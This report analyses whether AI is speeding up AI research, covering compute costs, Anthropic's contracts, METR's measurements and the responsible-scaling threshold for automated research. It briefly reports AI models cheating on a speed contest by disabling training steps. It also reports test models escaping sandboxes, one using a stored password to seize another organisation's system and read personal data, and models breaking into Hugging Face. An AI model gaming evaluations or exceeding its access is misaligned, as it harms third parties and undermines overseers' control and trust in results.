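A company that spends most of its research compute on exploration can use more money to test more ideas, without training a larger model. But its rivals also benefit from what it finds. If one company spends $5 billion to find a good method and a rival can copy it with only the $500 million final run, the first company may not stay ahead long enough to earn back the difference. Copying usually costs more than the final run, because rivals rarely learn everything that worked.

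### Customers and researchers compete for chips

Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so it can shift some compute between customers and research. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reports that Anthropic used a million Amazon chips, most of them to serve customers. In the evenings it used some for training runs, which it paused during the day when customers needed more.

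Sharing chips between customers and research by time of day helps only while some chips would otherwise sit idle. When customers could fill every chip, the company gives up revenue for each hour a chip spends on research.

Suppose a company can rent chips for $2 an hour. Its customers would use 60,000 chips and pay $5 an hour for each. Research has diminishing returns, so the company expects an hour on each of the first 20,000 research chips to bring in $12 of later earnings, compared with $7 for each of the next 20,000 and $3 for each of the 20,000 after that. It gives each chip to the most valuable remaining use.

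| | Chips serving customers | Chips doing research | Revenue per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 chips available, customers pay $5 | 60,000 | 60,000 | $300,000 |
| 80,000 chips available, customers pay $5 | 40,000 | 40,000 | $200,000 |
| 80,000 chips available, customers pay $8 | 60,000 | 20,000 | $480,000 |

Research only has to be worth more than the $2 rent when chips are plentiful, but it has to be worth more than the sale it replaces when they are scarce. In the last row, the company earns 60% more than in the first but does a third as much research. So rising revenue can reduce research while the company can't get more chips.

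Anthropic kept a large share of its compute for research even when chips were scarce. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. Yet at least two thirds of Anthropic's compute spending in that half-year went to uses other than serving customers. Each dollar spent on serving them brought in about $5.50 after partner fees and marketing, so Anthropic gave up a lot of money if it could have used the other chips to serve more customers. It may have expected research to be worth even more. The customers it turned away may also have been less profitable than average, and some training hardware may have been hard to reassign.

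### Why more money may not buy more compute soon

A company that needs chips within a few months has to rent existing ones. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing capacity because its long-term contracts did not cover demand, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. This capacity cost significantly more than long-term capacity. The purchase and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations were main reasons for the quarter's $567 million operating loss.

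Higher prices reduce the amount of research that a given budget buys. If a company doubles its compute budget while compute prices rise by 40%, it gets only 43% more compute.

Short-term purchases also mostly move compute from one company to another. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, agreed in May to rent capacity in its Colossus data centres to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). By October, Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered the full capacity. This gives Anthropic many more chips, but xAI's researchers cannot use them.

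Adding to the total supply takes longer, because suppliers have to make the chips and find somewhere to run them. Memory was already scarce enough to matter in May 2026. In one-line summaries that month, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, and that memory had grown to nearly two thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components. At that share, a 50% rise in memory prices would make a chip's components about a third more expensive. If the price of the finished chip rose by the same percentage, a fixed budget would buy about a quarter fewer chips.

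Power is often harder to get than land. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a usable site as one with a large grid connection, permits, equipment and builders ready to start. Anthropic and its partner Fluidstack are using five such sites, with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment, because several developers working in parallel can build faster than one. The lenders behind Anthropic's first large order of Google-designed chips will release their money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks of chips arrive.

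In June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform how they connect data centres and other large users to the grid, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Reform could speed up connections or make them more expensive. Construction pauses already put some of the capacity expected for 2028 at risk.

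Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute at the leading companies. It noted that investors had provided nearly $50 billion of debt for a programme Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders later became much more cautious, especially towards weaker borrowers, but Anthropic still raised over $100 billion in November.

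The same debt gives a rough idea of how much compute $105 billion could buy. Investors committed $34.5 billion for a little over a gigawatt of chips and $15.2 billion for buildings with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. If the loans cover most of the cost, a gigawatt costs around $45 billion, so $105 billion would pay for a little over two gigawatts. If Anthropic ordered that capacity now and its usual lead time applied, researchers would get it between late 2027 and the spring of 2028.

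### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic gets most of its compute by signing contracts years ahead. Published totals for these contracts differ widely because they count different things.

| Total | Date in 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | 29 September | Expected spending over a decade, from a confidential draft of the filing |
| $782–807 billion | 26 October | Outside tallies of the deals named in the public filing, mixing minimum payments, maximum payments and estimates |
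| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases |
| $900.9 billion | November, at the listing | A later total, slightly higher than Anthropic's of 2 November |

Anthropic owed about 80% of the $518 billion whether or not it used the capacity, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). The largest part was $161.2 billion for equipment leases related to the chip designer Broadcom.

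The October tallies include an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for Google-designed chips that Anthropic expects to receive from 2028 to 2031. Anthropic excludes these from its own total because the contracts set no fixed amount. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* puts all such arrangements at $150 billion to $175 billion. Adding them to the $895.4 billion gives more than $1 trillion.

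These payments extend to 2045, so the annual cost matters more than the total. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals with stated amounts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything. That is about one and a half times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic's revenue therefore has to keep growing for it to afford its orders, though it can grow more slowly than it did in 2026.

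Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that many of Anthropic's customers have made no matching promise. Amodei said in a podcast early in 2026 that a company could go bankrupt if it ordered compute for tenfold annual growth and got only fivefold growth, or if the growth came a year late.

A moderate revenue shortfall could nevertheless help research for a while. Suppose a company owes $100 billion a year for compute, has $60 billion of other annual costs and expects revenue of $200 billion. If revenue is only $120 billion, it loses $40 billion a year. But it owes the $100 billion whether or not customers use the chips, so it can give the idle ones to researchers at little extra cost. A reserve of $200 billion would cover these losses for five years. If revenue were $80 billion, the reserve would last only two and a half years, and investors would probably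 demand cuts before then.

Some of Anthropic's contracts are more flexible. It can leave the SpaceX deal, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. SpaceX can leave too, so Anthropic might lose the chips when they are scarcest. The cloud company Nscale, whose contract is worth up to $44.6 billion, can bill only for capacity it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted.

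### What automated research costs

For AI to take over research, a company has to get more from a dollar spent on AI researchers than from one spent on people. METR measured this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. By the time of the study, contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 recorded steps.

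METR estimated the cost of human labor by interviewing two of the most active contributors and by asking an AI model to judge the effort behind each step, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. METR calls the estimate very uncertain.

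It then gave several AI models the record-holding program from March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000 per run on experiments and its own operation. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 made the program about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the models' ideas usable, but described most of them as adjusting settings. Some models also cheated, for example by switching off part of the training just before the finish.

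METR summarises such results as an expenditure horizon, the budget at which people start to achieve more improvement than AI for the same money. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. So the best models could find some cheap improvements, but spending more on the models soon stopped helping.

The comparison depends heavily on the wage, and frontier researchers cost far more than $150 an hour. At $1,000 an hour, 16 hours would cost $16,000, whereas Opus 4.8 gained 1.5% for at most $10,000, or under $7,000 per 1%. At that wage, an AI company might prefer the agent, unless its researchers work much faster than the contest's volunteers. The task also suits AI unusually well, because a training run takes two minutes and a clock measures the result. In frontier research, a single experiment can cost more than the whole $10,000 budget.

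METR tested the models alone, while most researchers use AI as a tool. People who knew when to rely on the agents might do better than people or agents alone, although METR found in earlier work that people working with AI sometimes did worse than people alone. METR also did not test the latest models. The Decoder notes that one of these, Opus 5, scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar puzzles, where Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%. A gain that large makes the low expenditure horizons a poor guide to what newer models would achieve, but ARC-AGI-3 does not measure research ability, and nobody has published a comparison like METR's for Opus 5.

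### Whether compute can replace researchers

At AI companies, compute already costs more than people. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads a research group at Nvidia, said that for his team the cost of compute is "far beyond the costs of the employees" (quoted in Buntz 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*). Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. In the first half of that year, its compute for training, research and internal use cost over $2 million per employee at an annual rate, counting employees who do no research.

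Research needs both good ideas and the chips to test them, so high spending on compute doesn't mean that compute can replace researchers. The relevant elasticity of substitution here is between compute and research labour, rather than between tasks. The table shows how much research output would rise if AI multiplied research labour while experimental compute stayed the same, assuming both start out equally important.

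| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times |

An unlimited supply of AI researchers could at most double output if the elasticity were 1/2, but there would be no such limit if it were 2.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from the history of leading AI companies. Their answer depended on their economic model. In one version, compute and labour replaced each other easily. In another, which allowed for the growing size of the best AI models, each strictly limited what the other could contribute.

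Model size affects how many experiments a company can run, because some ideas work only at a large scale. Suppose researchers have to test each idea with 1% of the compute of the largest training run. If that run becomes ten times larger, each test needs ten times as much compute, and the same stock of chips allows only a tenth as many tests. If researchers can learn enough from small models instead, the number of tests stays the same.

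A low elasticity would hurt the software loop more than the economic loop, because the software loop adds AI researchers without adding chips. If a company with more revenue doubles both its AI researchers and its experimental compute, the ratio between them stays the same, so neither becomes a bottleneck.

If AI lacks research taste, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest it may, adding AI researchers helps less and less unless the number of people also rises. By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September, yet its headcount had grown by about 170% in a year, as Financial Express reported. This growth fits the idea but doesn't prove it, because many of the new employees may work in sales or support.

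Data could also become a bottleneck, because high-quality data may not grow as fast as compute, even though companies can pay experts to write examples. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from existing data, which would reduce the problem.

### Pauses for safety and security

Some delays in 2026 had little to do with money or chips. Anthropic put off the long first stage of building a new frontier model, called pre-training, for more than a month while it strengthened its defences against theft of the model. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company disclosed the delay in its prospectus.

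Anthropic also paused some of its higher-risk reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It did so after four models reached external computer systems during security tests that should have had no internet access. One used a stored password to take control of another organisation's system and accessed someone's personal data. Anthropic said it had found no sign that the models were trying to evade human oversight.

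OpenAI stopped some training after its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, and had delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

During a pause, a company can still use many of its chips to serve customers or run safer experiments. The bigger harm is that its next model comes out later. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from its newest models, and it warned investors that pauses could delay sales. Companies can spend more on security and testing to make pauses shorter, but they still have to find out what went wrong before they can safely restart. If AI does more of the research with less supervision, the incidents that lead to pauses could become more frequent, and the pauses would offset some of the time that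 automation saves.

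## Whether automated research is speeding up AI progress yet

The fourth premise is that, as AI does more of the work, AI research improves AI fast enough to overcome diminishing returns. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the core loop was still too weak to sustain itself. Seven weeks later, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Both can be true, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace of progress.

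### How strong the core loop is

For their estimate, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into one quantity, research effort. The strength of the core loop is then the product of three elasticities, and progress sustains itself if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

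The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. When progress is steady, this return equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. A 2024 study found that algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled each year. The leading companies' staff and the world's stock of AI chips also roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1.

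They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and assume that a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency improves a model as much as ten times the training compute. Across existing models, ten times the compute is associated with about 15 more ECI points, which gives an elasticity of about 6.5 points per unit increase in the natural log of compute.

They had almost no direct evidence on how research effort responds to capability, so they calculated how strong the response would have to be to meet the condition. Research effort would have to rise by 1/6.5, or about 15%, for each ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

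They then compared this threshold with recent experience. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit from AI for engineers. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out at 9% per point, which gives the core loop a strength of about 0.6. Reaching the threshold would have taken at least a ninefold gain.

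### How far off the estimate could be

The 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and an engineer who works four times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. If the true gain at Anthropic was twofold, each ECI point added about 4%, and the core loop's strength is about 0.3.

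However, an average over 16 points hides any recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the latest ECI points may be worth more than 9% each.

The return to research is also uncertain. The threefold estimate of yearly algorithmic progress covers only pre-training, and estimates for all stages of building a model range from 3.5-fold to tenfold. Research effort may also be growing faster than before. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The threshold is very sensitive to these growth rates.

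| Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth of research effort | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | about 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% to 8% |
| 3-fold | 10-fold | more than 30% |

If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the 9% estimate is already above the threshold. Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the response of research effort from a company's budget. If the company spends efficiently, the share of its budget that goes to running AI researchers indicates how much they contribute. An older study implies that raising a model's score by one ECI point is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of it. Even at 30%, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. No company publishes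 that share. OpenAI's must have started at 1% of research compute or less, because it later grew 100-fold, but it could now be anywhere from a few percent to most of research compute.

### What the economic loop would add

The calibration leaves out the economic loop, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to be slower. Even a slow loop adds to the total feedback, so if more capable AI earns any additional money, the omission makes self-sustaining acceleration look further away than it is.

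The omission could be large. The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is that revenue rises tenfold for every 15 ECI points. If the additional capability caused all of that growth, a 15-point gain would bring in ten times the revenue, which would buy ten times the training compute. That compute would add another 15 points, so progress could continue at the same pace even if AI did no research.

Gains in capability almost certainly didn't cause all of the growth in revenue, but a much weaker effect might be enough to bring the total above 1. Suppose the core loop has a strength of 0.6, compute makes up two thirds of research spending, and compute purchases rise in proportion to revenue. The total then passes 1 if a gain of 15 ECI points multiplies revenue by about 1.75. If compute purchases rise by only 0.6% for each 1% rise in revenue, as Anthropic's research compute spending did in early 2026,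 the same gain has to multiply revenue by about 2.5. With a core loop of 0.3, the two thresholds rise to about 2.6 and 5.

The best models have gained about 14 ECI points a year, and the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has grown each year by more than most of these requirements. Nobody knows how much of that growth came from better models, so the calculation can't establish that the loop is above the threshold. But it implies that the published result is weak evidence against self-sustaining acceleration for a company that can turn its revenue into compute, because that result covers only the core loop.

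### What the companies measure

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge who had led each part of it.

The 26% measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster research progressed. If Claude relieved the staff of 26% of their work and nothing else changed, they would have about 35% more time for the rest, which alone would not double the pace of research. But the 26% leaves out Claude's help with work that people lead.

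Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and found that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year (quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). But the data cover only a few months, and companies probably give AI the easiest work first.

Anthropic also reported that the code its engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to work out what that implies for research. One commenter on Kwa's post considered researchers who used to split their time evenly between coding and other work, with both equally necessary. Even if coding became instant, they could only double their other work, so they could use only twice as much code. An eightfold rise means either that other work limits research less strictly than in this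 example or that much of the new code contributes little. Kwa's colleagues disagree about how to model the effect on research.

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the research priorities. OpenAI measured the system's performance itself. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting 4 to 8 hours. OpenAI's success rate therefore overstates what the system can do alone, although a system that needs occasional help can still save researchers time.

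### How AI does on real research questions

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) that results on OpenAI's real research tasks have stayed flat. Scores on public benchmarks rose quickly over the same period. If Naam is right, a gain in ECI points may help research less than the calibration assumes, because a model can get better at benchmark problems without becoming a more useful researcher. But OpenAI's researchers may be getting more help from newer models in ways that a fixed set of tasks doesn't measure.

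Kirgis and colleagues tested research ability more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave AI agents the questions behind two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have seen the answers in training. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 did all of the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on one of the questions.

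Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers who have already answered a question themselves may judge other answers harshly. Still, the agents managed the engineering but failed at the research as a whole, which suggests that judgement was a bigger obstacle than coding.

Anthropic's own evidence on judgement is more favourable. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison of research decisions by Claude and by human researchers. Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. Choosing the better next step in an existing project is easier than deciding what a project should be about, so a model could do well in this comparison and still fail as the agents did.

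### What METR found inside Anthropic

The strongest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, saw data on computing power, algorithmic efficiency, staff and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Some METR staff helped write the calibration, so the two studies are not fully independent.

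METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

Part of the acceleration shows only in models that Anthropic hasn't released. Anthropic estimated the acceleration at 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. The public ECI trend has stayed almost straight partly because it leaves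 out such models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. Employees told METR that AI mostly helped people with their research and made few fully autonomous contributions.

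In informal polls, employees using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By the calibration's method, a doubling would put Anthropic above the 15% threshold if the new model scored less than about 4.5 ECI points above Mythos 5. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because employees answered with little thought and speeding up employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

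METR's main result fits the calibration better than it first seems to. A loop with a constant strength of 0.5 doesn't sustain itself, but it eventually doubles the pace of progress, and one with a strength of 0.6, which doesn't sustain itself either, makes it 2.5 times as fast. A self-sustaining loop would also double the pace on its way to higher speeds, so one measurement can't distinguish the two cases. Several measurements with the same method could, if growth in compute and staff stayed roughly constant.

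The index may also exaggerate the speedup. Training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year, and if that pace didn't change, all of the additional progress must have come from better algorithms and data. By the calibration's figures, algorithmic efficiency would then have to be rising about 30-fold a year, up from threefold. METR notes that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, and that the index mostly covers tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic could have made its models much better at such tasks without improving their other skills as much.

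METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepted that this makes the work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that is hard to measure.

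### What Anthropic told investors about the threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its plan for managing the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways of meeting it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two used to. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects such a doubling.

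Anthropic's position on the doubling changed within three months.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report | Progress has sped up by less than a factor of 2 |
| 2 November | First amended prospectus | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, but no current model exceeds it |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
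| 10 November | Second amended prospectus | It has met the threshold, because of what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress |

The August finding was a close call. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's report, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

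The November statements are narrower than many headlines suggested. Anthropic did not claim that any existing model had met the threshold or that AI could build its successor unaided. The Mythos 5.2 system card says that the model does not seem close to replacing Anthropic's research staff. Anthropic also didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. A doubling of the pace of progress does not imply self-sustaining acceleration, since progress could settle at the higher speed.

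Anthropic admitted to investors that it noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards. Benchmark scores can show faster progress only once a model exists, months after the research behind it. This delay is a good reason to count expectations as evidence, but outsiders then have to trust forecasts they can't see.

A prospectus is an awkward source for such a claim. Investors can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, so its lawyers have reason to include warnings about events that may never happen. The company is also selling shares, which buyers may pay more for if they think its models are about to improve twice as fast. 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) mentions sceptics who see the warning as promotion. However, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to demanding work, such as recording all critical AI development and searching the records for suspicious behaviour by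 people or AI. METR had also reported about the same speedup five days before the second amendment, after Anthropic invited it to review internal data.

Amodei wrote on 30 November that AI could not yet build its successors without human intervention but might be able to in the near future. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has sometimes released models only two and a half months apart. At that pace, a 14-day wait would lengthen each round of improvement by less than a fifth, while a wait of 60 to 90 days could roughly double it.

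### What companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could release to make the estimate more precise.

| Data | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024 | How fast algorithms are improving |
| Staff numbers, with researchers and engineers counted separately | Growth of human research effort |
| Spending on experiments and on running AI researchers | Growth of total research effort and AI's part in it |
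| The share of technical advances that AI produced | How much AI contributes to discovery |
| Efficiency gains measured on both small and large models | Whether better algorithms help without more training compute |

They also want companies to run experiments. A company could give a more capable model to randomly chosen teams and compare their output with that of other teams, which would directly measure the response of research effort. It could also vary how many researchers and how much experimental compute each team gets, to find out how well one replaces the other. That would be expensive, so they suggest instead varying the amount of AI labour, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

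METR saw several of these figures at Anthropic, including past gains in algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. So the information exists, but companies don't want to help their competitors by publishing it. They might be willing to publish growth rates or shares of spending without revealing which research methods worked.

For the economic loop, Cunningham and colleagues want to know how a company's cost of raising money changes when its models improve. This is easier to study now that Anthropic is listed, because anyone can compare its share price before and after a model release.
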